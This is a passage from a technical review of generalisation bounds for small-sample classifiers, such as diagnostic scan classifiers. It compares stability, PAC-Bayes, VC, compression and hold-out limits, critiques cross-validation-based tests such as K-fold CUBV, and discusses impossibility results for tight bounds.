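Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability, from 2002, is the strictest version. Let b be the largest change in the loss on any case that can result from replacing one training case, over all possible data sets. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the proof of a bound takes two steps. First, a training case and a new case come from the same population, so swapping them changes nothing on average except through the classifier, and the average gap between true and training loss is at most b. Second, replacing one case changes the gap by at most 2b + 1/n, so the gap on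 one sample rarely strays far from its average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + b + (2nb + 1) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The loss cannot be the error count, because no non-trivial classifier has b below 1 for that loss, an observation by Bousquet and Elisseeff that Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2017) repeat in *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation*. If two data sets lead to different labels for some patient, replacing the cases in the first set with those in the second, one at a time, must at some step flip the label with a single replacement.

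The hinge loss, capped at 1, avoids the problem and is never smaller than the error count. Take a linear classifier without an offset, and scale the features so that no case's vector is longer than 1. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus λ|w|², where w is the weight vector. Each case contributes only 1/n of the average, while the λ term holds the weights in place, so replacing a case moves w by at most 1/(λn). This gives b = 1/(λn), and the penalty becomes

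1/(λn) + (1 + 2/λ) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

A large λ makes training stable but keeps the weights small, since |w| cannot exceed 1/(2λ). With small weights, even correctly classified cases have a high hinge loss. The table shows the effect for n = 100 and δ = 0.05.

| λ | Penalty | Lowest possible training loss | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
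| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The first row corresponds to C = 1, a common setting in support vector software. Even at the best value of λ, 0.5, the limit cannot fall below 0.63, however well the two features separate the classes. Under those ideal conditions, the laboratory would need about 160 cases to get below 0.5. The average gap is at most 0.02, so almost all of the 0.63 comes from the step from the average gap to the gap for one particular sample.

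The leave-one-out version of the bound is hardly better. Removing a case moves the weights half as far as replacing one, but this lowers the best penalty by only 0.01. Cornec (2010), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser*, instead uses the VC dimension to bound the gap between leave-one-out error and true error. For the laboratory's lines, that bound is 6.6. Cornec calls such results sanity checks because they are worse than the ordinary VC bound. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári use a milder form of stability that averages over the population. It can work for error counts, but a laboratory cannot calculate it without knowing its population.

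### Certifying stability by computer

Uniform stability takes the worst case over all data sets, including ones that look nothing like the laboratory's. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, start from the observed data instead. At each training step, their software computes an interval for every weight that contains all the values the weight could take if up to a given number of training cases were replaced. The final intervals limit how much the loss on any case could change.

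Stability on one data set does not bound the gap for the whole population, so the method repeats the calculation with larger numbers of replaced cases and applies a discount to data sets further from the observed one. A correction factor then accounts for the chance that the observed sample is unusual. With the default discount and δ = 0.05, this factor is 3.9 at any sample size.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on artificial data, images and classifiers attached to language models. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other provably valid stability bounds. A rival bound that relied on numerical approximation repeatedly fell below the actual generalisation gap. The certified intervals widen with deeper networks or longer training, and the bounds can become vacuous. The main theorem bounds the average gap over all samples of size n, so it gives little information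 about the one classifier the laboratory has trained. They sketch a looser version for the single classifier and suggest it as a direction for further work.

### Borrowing a bound from a simpler model

Bazinet and colleagues leave the deployed classifier unchanged and compute an error bound for a simpler one, the surrogate. The deployed classifier can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the probability of disagreement. Disagreement can be measured on new cases without diagnoses, provided they were not used to train either model, and the exact binomial limit applies to the number of disagreements.

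Suppose the laboratory trains a complicated model on its 100 patients and uses the line through two cases as the surrogate. The two models disagree on 5 of 200 undiagnosed patients. If each bound may fail with probability 0.025, the upper limit is 0.43 for the surrogate's error rate and 0.06 for the disagreement rate. The limit on the complicated model's error rate is their sum, 0.49, whatever the model's size.

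Bazinet and colleagues calculated error bounds at δ = 0.01 for two image classifiers trained on tens of thousands of cases. The table gives these bounds, which apply to the deployed model.

| Source of the surrogate's bound | Handwritten digits | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
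| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Deployed model's test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Earlier bounds that apply to the unmodified networks were at least 87% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. The random subset did best on both tasks, and its bound comes from an ordinary hold-out test of the surrogate.

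## Bounds, hold-out tests and cross-validation on the same data

A hold-out test worked best for those two image classifiers, but the researchers had tens of thousands of cases to spare.

The laboratory in the running example can make a first comparison on paper. With all 100 cases in training and 20 errors, sample compression gave a limit of 0.42 for a line through two cases. If the laboratory instead trains on 60 cases and finds 8 errors in the other 40, the exact binomial limit is 0.33. A line trained on fewer cases may be worse, but even with 11 errors in the 40 (27.5%), the hold-out limit would be 0.41. Compression gives the better guarantee only if there are 12 or more errors. How much accuracy a classifier loses with 40 fewer training cases depends on the problem, so a full comparison needs experiments.

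### Classifiers tuned to each bound

Foong and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on samples of 30 and 60 cases, with δ = 0.1. An ordinary training method might suit one bound better than another, so they trained a separate neural network for each kind of bound to make that bound as low as possible on average.

Each task was a small classification problem on a line, with points drawn at random between −2 and 2 and labelled by the sign of a smooth random function. The labels contained no noise, and the two classes were about equally common. Each network took a whole data set as input and returned a normal distribution over the weights of a linear rule, which used bell-shaped features spread along the line. Foong and colleagues trained the networks on 80,000 such tasks, froze them, and computed the bounds on 1,024 new tasks. The bounds are valid because the new tasks did not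 influence the networks' settings.

For the test-set bounds, the network built a classifier from some of the cases and tested it on the rest. For the PAC-Bayes bounds, it built the prior from some of the cases and the posterior from all of them. Foong and colleagues varied the share of cases used to build the classifier or the prior from 0 to 80%.

The lowest PAC-Bayes bounds came from Catoni's form and from a convex function that the network learned, with 40% of the cases used for the prior. Both were slightly lower than any Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial bound, with 40% of the cases used for training and 60% for testing, was lower still.

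With 30 cases, that split leaves 18 for testing. If the classifier makes no errors, the Chernoff and binomial limits are both 0.12. With one error, the binomial limit is 0.20 and the Chernoff limit is 0.24. Even when the posterior equals the prior, PAC-Bayes bounds of the usual form can at best match the Chernoff limit, which puts them at a disadvantage to the binomial limit.

The binomial limit gave the best guarantee, but its classifier had learned from only 40% of the cases, and its true error was roughly twice that of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all of them. Noise-free tasks probably exaggerate this difference, because the classifier is uncertain only about where the label changes between neighbouring points, and every extra point narrows the gaps between them. Extra cases help less when the labels are noisy and a simple boundary is enough. In the depression scans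 that Flint and colleagues studied, accuracy levelled off at about 30 people.

A laboratory could not expect limits this low, because it does not have 80,000 similar tasks to learn from. It would also need a union bound to pick the best split after seeing the limits, a correction that Foong and colleagues left out to compare the bounds fairly. The PAC-Bayes limits cover only the Gibbs classifier. Foong and colleagues also caution that one-dimensional tasks may not represent realistic data.

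Langford had already compared the two approaches on real data in his 2005 tutorial. According to Foong and colleagues, he obtained reasonable PAC-Bayes guarantees on small data sets, but test-set bounds were tighter on data sets of about 145 cases. The formulas make this plausible. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of cases, and δ = 0.05. Holding out 45 of 145 cases and finding 9 errors gives an exact binomial upper limit of 0.32 on the error rate. The kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound, applied to all 145 cases, gives 0.38 with a KL of 5, and 0.33 even with a KL of zero.

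### A simulation from 50 to 5,000 cases

In 2026, Gorriz compared bounds based on the training error with bounds based on five-fold cross-validation. He simulated data with two features and two equally common classes. Each class had one large and one small cluster, and a straight line could separate most of the cases. The classifier was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. He used sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, with 60 data sets for each size, and measured the true error on 10,000 further cases. The true error fell only slightly, from 0.229 at n = 50 to 0.220 at n = 5,000.

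The table shows the average upper limits at the two extremes, with δ = 0.05. The row for Vapnik's ordinary form is calculated from the same average training errors, using Sauer's sum and the 1/n term.

| Limit | n = 50, training error | n = 50, five-fold | n = 5,000, training error | n = 5,000, five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.381 | 0.395 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.389 | 0.406 | 0.236 | 0.237 |
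| Calibrated on simulated data | 0.383 | 0.401 | 0.241 | 0.240 |
| Hölder | – | 0.609 | – | 0.261 |
| PAC-Bayes, square-root form | 0.600 | 0.994 | 0.264 | 0.319 |
| VC, original 1971 form | 1.000 | – | 0.441 | – |
| VC, Vapnik's ordinary form | 0.80 | – | 0.30 | – |

The three lowest limits are unproven. Hoeffding's formula holds for a classifier fixed before the data are seen, and Gorriz states that adding it to the training error of a fitted classifier does not automatically give a valid bound. This sum still had high coverage in these simulations because a linear classifier in two dimensions can overfit only a little. At n = 50 the average training error was 0.208, about 0.02 below the true error, and the Hoeffding term added to it was 0.173.

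The same formula, Hoeffding's limit, fails too often on harder data. When the best threshold is chosen on one pure-noise feature with 100 cases, the limit falls below the true error of 0.5 in 14% of samples, nearly three times the permitted rate.

Empirical Bernstein bounds replace the worst-case variance in Hoeffding's formula with the variance of the observed errors, so they are tighter when errors are rare. The constants in Gorriz's version are too small even for a rule fixed in advance. On an easy task with 200 cases and almost no errors, the average limit was 0.010. A fixed rule with a true error of 0.012 has a 9% chance of making no errors on 200 cases, and the formula would then give a limit below the rule's true error. The exact binomial limit for no errors in 200 cases is 0.015.

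A laboratory with a single data set could not compute the calibrated limits. Gorriz used half of the simulated data sets to measure the average gap between true and observed error, and how much the gap varied, then used these figures to set the penalty for the other half. He also tried a version that allows for mistakes in this calibration, but it gave a limit of 1 at every sample size, because with only 30 calibration data sets the allowance adds more than 2 to the limit. By the same formula, reducing the allowance to 0.25 would take more than 200,000 data sets.

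The VC limits are high because Gorriz used the loose 1971 form of the bound. His average limit was 1 up to n = 200, 0.827 at n = 500 and 0.669 at n = 1,000, and it did not fall below 0.5 until n = 5,000. With the same training errors, Vapnik's ordinary form gives 0.54 at n = 200 and 0.43 at n = 500, and it falls below 0.5 at about 270 cases. Tail inversion with the exact count of lines would bring the limit below 0.5 with even fewer cases.

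The high PAC-Bayes figure for cross-validation, 0.994, also arises because Gorriz computed a separate PAC-Bayes limit for each fold and averaged the five. The published values match a penalty based on only the cases in one fold, 10 at n = 50. Each fold's classifier was trained without those cases, so a test-set bound applies directly, and the KL term adds an unnecessary penalty for overfitting to them.

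Gorriz reports that, in small samples, limits based on the training error were tighter than those based on cross-validation. He attributes this to folds that contain too few cases from the minority clusters. The explanation is simpler for Hoeffding's formula. He added the same penalty of 0.173 to both estimates, so the limits differ by 0.014 only because the estimates do. The training error is lower because it is optimistic, which is a poor reason to prefer it.

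The evidence on coverage is limited because Gorriz used half of the 60 data sets for calibration, leaving 30 for each coverage figure. At n = 2,000, the calibrated limit held in 26 of the 30 when it used the training error and in 27 when it used cross-validation. The 95% interval for 27 out of 30 is 74% to 97%, which is compatible with the intended coverage. Even 30 successes out of 30 would show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, by the exact binomial limit.

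The simulation includes no hold-out test, but the result of one is easy to estimate. If a classifier trained on 25 of the 50 cases mislabelled 6 of the other 25, the exact binomial limit on its error would be 0.42, compared with 0.60 for PAC-Bayes, 0.61 for the Hölder limit and 0.80 for Vapnik's form. Training on 25 cases would probably reduce accuracy only slightly here, since going from 50 cases to 5,000 lowered the error by less than 0.01.

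In a second experiment, Gorriz kept the sample size at 200 and made the classes harder to separate. When the true error was 0.14, the average PAC-Bayes limit on the training error was 0.327, and every limit was below 0.5. When the true error was 0.36, the average limit was 0.560, and it was below 0.5 in only 5 of 30 data sets. A hold-out test with 29 errors in 80 cases gives a limit of 0.46, so a laboratory could use one to show that such a classifier beats chance, provided that training on the other 120 cases did not make it much worse.

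### Brain scans with a separate test group

Gorriz also applied the limits to brain scans from 376 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease. He set 94 aside and trained an autoencoder on the scans of the other 282, without using their diagnoses. The autoencoder compressed each scan into eight numbers. He then fitted one classifier to each number and another to all eight.

The classifiers that used one number had training errors between 0.28 and 0.35 and PAC-Bayes bounds between 0.435 and 0.499. The classifier that used all eight numbers had a training error of 0.277, but its bound was 0.530. Its KL divergence was 28.9, compared with about 6.4 for a single-number classifier, and this raised the bound by more than the lower training error reduced it.

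Gorriz used the 94 people only as an outside check and did not compute limits from them. The exact binomial formula gives limits of 0.36 to 0.45 for the eight single-number classifiers, each below the corresponding PAC-Bayes limit. For the classifier that uses all eight numbers, 27 errors in 94 give a limit of 0.37. The hold-out test shows that this classifier beats chance, which the PAC-Bayes bound could not establish.

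That comparison favours the hold-out test, which used 94 people whom the PAC-Bayes bound did not. If Gorriz had trained on all 376 people, and the training errors and KL had stayed the same, the single-number limits would have dropped to between 0.42 and 0.48. For some of the eight numbers, the PAC-Bayes limit would then have matched the hold-out limit or been slightly lower, but the limit for all eight together would still have been about 0.50. None of the PAC-Bayes limits is strictly proven, because the theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the sample, and the autoencoder was trained on the same 282 scans.

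In another check, Gorriz scrambled the diagnoses and refitted the single-number classifiers. The Hoeffding limits then averaged about 0.555, above chance as they should be. The average does not show how often individual limits fell below 0.5. He did not run this check for PAC-Bayes.

### Why cross-validated errors are hard to bound

The n results of a cross-validation are not independent tests, so the binomial formula does not apply to them. The K classifiers share most of their training cases. In five-fold cross-validation, any two of them have three quarters of their training cases in common. An unusual case can affect all the classifiers trained on it in the same way, so that their errors rise or fall together.

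A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose that the gap between true and observed error has the same standard deviation σ in every fold, and that any two folds have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average gap over K folds is then

σ² · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

If the folds were independent, it would be σ²/K. The average over K folds is therefore only as informative as an average over

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

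independent folds. Gorriz calls this the effective number of folds. (The abstract of his paper prints K² in the numerator by mistake, which would turn five independent folds into 25.) With ρ = 0.25, five folds are worth 2.5 and ten folds are worth 3.1. However many folds the laboratory uses, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 4.

The choice of ρ has a large effect in small samples. With 50 cases and five folds, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.173 if the folds are independent, 0.245 if ρ = 0.25 and 0.387 if ρ = 1. The Hölder limit in the table uses the penalty for ρ = 1. It relies on Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product without assuming independence. As a result, five folds of 10 cases give no tighter a guarantee than a single test on 10 cases.

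The laboratory cannot measure ρ from one round of cross-validation. The scatter between fold errors reflects σ²(1 − ρ), so a small scatter could mean that the errors vary little or that they vary together. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of the variance of K-fold cross-validation from a single run is unbiased for every population. Repeating cross-validation with new random folds does not solve the problem, because the new rounds use the same cases and so are correlated too.

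A bound on the average error of the fold classifiers also does not bound the error of the final classifier, which is trained on all n cases. In Gorriz's two-feature simulation, the two errors differed by only about 0.001 at n = 50, but the difference could be much larger with more features or fewer cases per feature.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, transfer a fold's result to the final classifier. Their proof treats each fold as an ordinary hold-out test, so correlation between folds does not invalidate the result. A union bound over the folds lets them use the fold with the lowest limit on error. They add to this a limit on how often that fold's classifier and the final one disagree, measured on further unlabelled cases, much as Bazinet and colleagues do with a surrogate.

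In the full method, Göring and colleagues test a simpler rule in place of the fold's neural network. The rule gives each image the majority label among its nearest neighbours, with closeness measured in the network's last hidden layer. The limit is the sum of the rule's error, its disagreement with the fold's network, and the disagreement between the fold's network and the final one. They add the simpler rule because its error shows how well the network has grouped the classes.

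The results are good with tens of thousands of training images. With five folds, the certified upper limit on error was 2.6% for a network on handwritten digits and 12.4% for one on CIFAR-10 photographs. The best limit on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was 44.6%. The limits are much weaker for small samples. With 100 cases and five folds of 20, the first two terms of the bound add up to at least 0.73, even if the simpler rule makes no errors and never disagrees with the network.

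A laboratory can drop the nearest-neighbour rule and use exact binomial limits instead. Suppose it trains a line on 60 cases, finds 8 errors in the other 40, and then trains its final line on all 100. The two lines disagree on 5 of 200 undiagnosed patients. If each limit may fail with probability 0.025, the limits are 0.356 for the first line's error and 0.057 for the disagreement. These add up to a limit of 0.41 on the final line's true error. This is close to the 0.42 from sample compression, and the laboratory can use the line it trained on every case.

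### Confidence intervals for cross-validation

Many studies report the average of the fold errors with an interval based on the scatter between folds. Under the model above, with five folds and ρ = 0.25, this method gives a standard error of about 0.39σ, but the true standard deviation of the average is 0.63σ, so the interval is about 40% too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, whose work Gorriz summarises, likewise found that such intervals cover the true error less often than they should.

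Statisticians have proposed several fixes. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2003 the problems caused by ignoring variation from the choice of training cases. Bayle and colleagues later derived intervals that are valid when the training method is stable. These methods give useful error bars, but they depend on assumptions about the training method or on approximations that improve as n grows.

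Bates and colleagues proposed nested cross-validation, which estimates how far an ordinary cross-validation result tends to be from the true error. It sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares the result with the error on the fold set aside. Repeating this for many random splits gives an estimate of the typical discrepancy, which is used instead of the variation between folds to set the width of the confidence interval. The method requires many more training runs than ordinary cross-validation. It also relies on a normal approximation, so its coverage is not guaranteed for every population at n = 50.

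Gorriz and colleagues tried nested cross-validation on small simulated samples with few features. Its intervals had better coverage than the simple ones, but their width varied considerably between samples, so the width a laboratory gets from a single data set depends partly on chance.

### K-fold CUBV

In 2024, Gorriz and colleagues proposed K-fold cross upper-bound validation (K-fold CUBV), a test of whether two groups differ. It trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart, computes the cross-validated error, and adds a PAC-Bayes penalty. The test reports a difference if the sum is at most 0.5.

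The penalty comes from a PAC-Bayes bound for linear rules. Write r for the observed error and A for (KL + ln(1/δ))/n. For any fixed λ above 1/2, the limit is

r + (r + 2λ²A) / (2λ − 1).

Gorriz and colleagues then choose the λ that gives the lowest limit, r + A + √(A² + 2rA). For 20 errors in 100 cases, a KL of 5 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.48. The kl form gives 0.42 for the same figures, so the formula is loose even with the best λ.

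The proof has a gap at this step. The laboratory must fix λ, like β in Catoni's form, before seeing the data, unless it divides δ among the values it tries. Gorriz also warned in his 2026 paper against taking the minimum after seeing the data.

The theorem bounds the true error of rules drawn from the posterior, using their training error on the n cases. K-fold CUBV replaces this training error with the cross-validated error of K other classifiers, and no theorem covers that substitution. The cross-validated error is usually higher, so the substitution probably makes the test more cautious, but this has not been proved.

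The test's confidence level is also unclear. Gorriz and colleagues use the symbol η for both the probability that the bound fails and the threshold for the error, and they suggest a value of 0.5. If taken literally, this value lets the bound fail in half of all samples. With the same 20 errors and KL, it would lower the limit from 0.48 to 0.42.

Despite these problems, K-fold CUBV produced few false positives in simulations. Gorriz and colleagues drew two groups from the same normal distribution, with sample sizes from 20 to 500 and one to six features, so any difference a test found was a false positive. K-fold CUBV found differences in fewer than 5% of samples in every setting, while a permutation test based on ten-fold cross-validation exceeded 5% in some.

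Part of that excess probably comes from how they computed the p-value. They divided the number of scrambled data sets that did at least as well as the real one by the total number of scrambled data sets plus one. The standard formula also adds one to the numerator, because the real labelling is itself one possible arrangement of the labels. With 100 scrambled data sets and a threshold of 0.05, leaving this out raises the false-positive rate to as much as 5.9%. The excess is therefore weak evidence against cross-validation when the permutation p-value is computed correctly.

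Gorriz and colleagues also ran experiments in which they generated one sample and reshuffled its folds 100 times. This measures how much the choice of folds matters for that sample, but it cannot measure a false-positive rate. If the sample happens to show a difference between two groups drawn from the same distribution, most of the 100 reshuffles will show it too.

Because the test is conservative, it has less power. When each group consisted of several clusters that a line could not fully separate, K-fold CUBV needed about 200 cases to detect a difference of four standard deviations between the groups, and about 300 for a difference of three. Gorriz and colleagues also applied it to brain measurements from 400 people, in four groups from healthy to diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. It produced fewer false positives than cross-validation alone, but did poorly with small samples and many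 features. They recommend using it alongside cross-validation, not in place of it, to check whether a reported accuracy is likely to hold up.

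## When a bound is too loose or does not apply

In Gorriz's simulations, the VC limit was valid but too loose to be useful in small samples, while Hoeffding's formula gave low limits that no theorem supports. A loose bound gets tighter with more data or a better proof, but an invalid bound can be too low in nearly every sample, and readers cannot tell this from its value.

### How many cases a useful limit needs

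The table shows roughly how many cases a linear rule needs to reach a limit below 0.5, or a limit of 0.3 (a penalty of 0.1), if it mislabels 20% of its training cases and δ = 0.05. The sample compression columns apply the exact binomial formula to the earlier count of 2 × C(n, d) boundaries, each passing through d cases.

| Features d | Limit below 0.5, Vapnik's form | Limit below 0.5, compression | Penalty 0.1, Vapnik's form | Penalty 0.1, compression |
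|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 35 | 2,180 | 295 |
| 2 | 250 | 55 | 3,020 | 530 |
| 10 | 780 | 235 | 9,770 | 2,540 |
| 100 | 6,650 | 2,380 | 85,600 | 25,800 |

Even with the tighter formula, each extra feature requires about 24 more cases for a limit below 0.5 and about 260 more for a penalty of 0.1. If the classifier gets 20% of the test cases wrong, a held-out test needs 15 cases for a limit below 0.5 or 65 for a limit of 0.3, whatever the number of features. The laboratory still needs enough other cases to train a classifier that performs this well.

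### A floor that no proof can lower

Uniform bounds need a minimum number of cases that no better proof can reduce, although compression needs three to seven times fewer cases than Vapnik's form. A simple population shows where this minimum comes from.

Suppose the population contains only h kinds of case, all equally common, and the class of rules can label them in every possible way. For straight lines, these could be three kinds of patient at the corners of a triangle. Suppose also that every diagnosis is a coin toss, so that every rule has a true error of 0.5. Each kind of case appears about n/h times in the sample, and the rule with the fewest training errors gives each kind whichever label happened to be more common. In t coin tosses, the difference between heads and tails averages about √(2t/π). The best rule's training error is therefore about

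0.5 − 0.4 · √(h/n).

For straight lines and 100 cases, the gap is about 0.07. In general, the gap stays above 0.1 until n reaches about 16h, or 1,600 cases for a linear rule with 100 features. A uniform bound must hold for this population too, so its penalty must be at least as large as the gap.

Leboeuf and colleagues trace the general result, a lower bound of order √(h/n), to work by Vapnik and by Anthony and Shawe-Taylor in the 1990s. Bounds that shrink faster rely on assumptions about the labels, for example that few cases are almost equally likely to have either label. Leboeuf and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to check when the population is unknown.

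### When features outnumber cases

If the labels of n cases are coin tosses, the probability that some linear rule fits them all is Cover's count of the labellings that linear rules can produce, divided by 2ⁿ. With 100 cases, this probability is about 4% for 40 features, 50% for 49 and about 98% for 59. With 99 or more features it is 1, so a linear rule can fit any labels with zero training error.

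Suppose the laboratory measures 99 features and finds a rule with no training errors. Vapnik's formula depends only on the training error, n, h and δ, and all four would be the same if the diagnoses were random. A valid bound must be at least 0.5 for random diagnoses, so any bound that uses only these four numbers must also be at least 0.5 for the real ones.

Tail inversion is the tightest VC formula. In the example by Leboeuf and colleagues with h = 50 and no training errors, its limit first drops below 1 at about 54 cases, just above h, and below 0.5 at about 400.

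Large neural networks are in the same position, yet many of them predict new cases well. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) starts from the fact that such networks often reach almost zero training error on real data, while the same architectures can also fit random labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives examples of models with more parameters than training cases for which even the tightest uniform bound, covering only the rules that the training method picks on typical samples, fails to explain the small gap between training error and error on new cases.

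### Whether any bound can be tight for every such model

A bound can use more information than the training error, such as the margins or the size of the weights, but Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no such bound is tight in all situations. Their theorem covers every estimate that depends only on the training cases, the finished rule and the class of rules.

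The proof compares two situations that look identical from the data. Both draw n training cases from h points that the class can label in every possible way, with n at most h/2. In the first, the training method always outputs a particular rule f if f fits the sample, and f is the true labelling, so its true error is 0. In the second, the method picks f at random from all the rules that fit the sample. The rule is then right on the sampled points and wrong on about half of the others, which gives a true error of at least (h − n)/2h. The sample and the rule are the same in both situations, so the estimate is the same too, and it must be wrong by at least (h − n)/4h in one of them.

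At n = h/2, this error is 1/8. For the laboratory's 100 cases and 1,000 features, h is 1,001 and the error is 0.225. This error affects roughly half of the combinations of population and training method in the theorem.

A bound may also take the training method into account, but Gastpar and colleagues show that if the method learns part of a problem well, the bound cannot be tight on all of it. Their example uses parity rules, which check whether the number of ones among certain yes-or-no features is odd or even. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned rule has a true error of either 0 or 0.5. Some methods favour certain parity rules and therefore learn them from few cases. If there are fewer cases than features, any estimate of such a method's error is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14.

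These theorems rule out a bound that is tight everywhere, but not bounds that are tight in particular cases, such as the compression limit of 0.15 for a rule that uses a single gene out of 2,000. They also do not cover validation sets, because held-out cases give information about the rule that the training cases lack. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge two objections to their interpretation. Tightness in all situations may not matter, and a user can often check on a trained model whether a bound is tight. They suggest that anyone who proposes a new bound should state the populations or training methods for which it is meant to be tight.

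Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* They prove a stronger negative result for samples of at most √h/10 cases. For suitable populations, and for methods that always pick from a certain set of rules when one of them fits, any estimate is off by at least 0.25 at least one time in six. With 100 cases, the result applies only if h is at least a million, which is the scale of a linear rule on whole brain scans.

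The same paper also shows that tight bounds exist for training methods whose loss changes little when several training cases are removed. If removing 20 cases hardly changes the classifier's errors, the laboratory can train on the other 80, test on the 20, and apply the result to the classifier trained on all 100. Gastpar and colleagues also relate the existence of tight bounds to how much the method's loss varies. They leave open what happens for sample sizes between √h and h, and whether a single quantity can determine in general when tight bounds exist.

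### Features chosen with the same labels

A bound is invalid if the laboratory searched more rules than the penalty counts. Suppose it measures 1,000 independent features unrelated to the diagnosis. It picks the feature whose best threshold makes the fewest errors on its 100 cases, and calculates a limit as if it had measured only that feature.

For one feature, there are 2 × 100 = 200 rules to count under compression, and the limit is below 0.5 if the threshold makes 31 errors or fewer. This happens in 0.4% of samples for a noise feature fixed in advance, but in 98% for the best of 1,000 noise features. The best feature's threshold typically makes 29 errors, which gives a limit of 0.47, although the true error is 0.5. If the laboratory counts all 200,000 rules, the limit is 0.55 and the guarantee holds.

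The brain-imaging studies had this problem with partial least squares. The pipeline of Górriz and colleagues also selects measurements beforehand by analysis of variance, which compares group averages. If such a pipeline keeps nine of 429 measurements per person in a sample of 240 and combines them into one feature, Vapnik's penalty for a threshold on that feature is 0.27. But the finished classifier is a linear rule in nine measurements, chosen from about 10¹⁸ possible sets of nine. Accounting for both raises the penalty to 0.63, so the limit is vacuous even if the rule makes no errors.

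Hold-out testing accounts for this kind of search if the laboratory selects and combines features using only the training cases. It fails if the laboratory selects features on all 100 cases before splitting them, because the best-scoring noise feature would then be right about 71% of the time on the test cases as well.

### Tuning and picking the lowest limit

The laboratory can tune the weight penalty of its support vector machine without loosening a uniform bound, but choosing among settings that change the class, such as the number of features, does loosen it. Allowing for ten such settings, each with an equal share of δ, raises Vapnik's penalty from 0.447 to 0.472.

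A test set used for tuning needs the same correction. If the laboratory compares ten classifiers on the same 40 held-out cases and the best one makes 8 errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.41 instead of 0.33.

The laboratory might also calculate several limits on the same classifier and report the lowest. Each one may fail in 5% of samples, so the lowest of four could fail in up to 20%. Dividing δ by four restores the guarantee, and the compression limit for two features and 20 errors rises only from 0.42 to 0.44. Gorriz warns against the same practice when choosing algorithms, numbers of folds or sets of features by their upper limits.

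### Repeated scans and new hospitals

More careful counting cannot repair the next two problems, because they break the assumptions behind every bound so far.

Suppose 100 held-out scans come from ten people, ten scans each, and the classifier is either right about all of a person's scans or wrong about all of them. Then 20 errors in 100 scans amount to 2 errors in 10 people, and the exact limit is 0.51, not the 0.28 that the formula for 100 independent cases gives. If the scans came from 50 people, two each, the limit would be 0.32. A hold-out test has this problem too, and it gets worse if one person's scans are in both the training and test sets, since the classifier may then recognise the person instead of the disease. The laboratory should split its data by person and use the number of people as n.

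A change of hospital or scanner also invalidates both kinds of limit, since both describe the population that supplied the cases. Suppose a share s of the new hospital's patients are of a kind that the old population lacked, while the rest resemble the old patients. If the classifier mislabels all the new kind, its error there can be as high as

(1 − s) · R + s.

With a limit of 0.42 on R and s = 0.10, this is 0.48, and at s = 0.14 it exceeds 0.5. The old data contain no information about s. Gorriz proposes adding a term for such differences to the bound, but leaves calculating it and testing with one scanning site left out at a time to future work. The most direct remedy is to collect diagnosed cases at the new hospital. If the classifier makes 4 errors on 20 of them, the exact limit for that hospital is 0.40.

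### Ranking classifiers with a loose bound

A valid but loose limit might still rank classifiers correctly. Vapnik's form does this crudely. With 100 cases, adding a second feature lowers the limit only if it removes more than five training errors, and going from two features to ten lowers it only if that removes more than 24. The laboratory's line makes only 20 training errors, so the bound would reject the ten-feature rule however well it performed.

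Gorriz's results show that choosing the classifier with the lowest limit can mean choosing a worse one. In one simulation he weighted four sources of data about the same people in two ways, once to minimise the observed error and once to minimise an upper limit calibrated on other simulated samples. With 50 cases, the weights that minimised the limit gave a lower limit than those that minimised the observed error (0.484 against 0.533) but a higher true error (0.389 against 0.357). The two limits were close from 200 cases and identical at 5,000. Similarly, the brain-scan classifier that used all eight numbers had the highest PAC-Bayes limit but one of the lowest errors on new people.

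The best evidence for ranking comes from the Genoa experiments with support vector machines and the work on bacterial genomes. In Genoa, such penalties sometimes chose settings better than hold-out testing did, and in the genome work a compression bound replaced cross-validation. Leboeuf and colleagues also recommend VC bounds for choosing the size of decision trees and rule lists, whose VC dimension one can calculate or approximate. In all these applications, the penalty was for a simple class of rules.

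Bounds for neural networks have a poorer record. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same network on the same clothing images and changed one training setting at a time. The test error barely changed, but the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights that appears in some bounds, started near 10⁵ with one standard optimiser and near 0.1 with another. When they scrambled more and more of the labels, a tenfold change in the learning rate reversed the path norm's trend.

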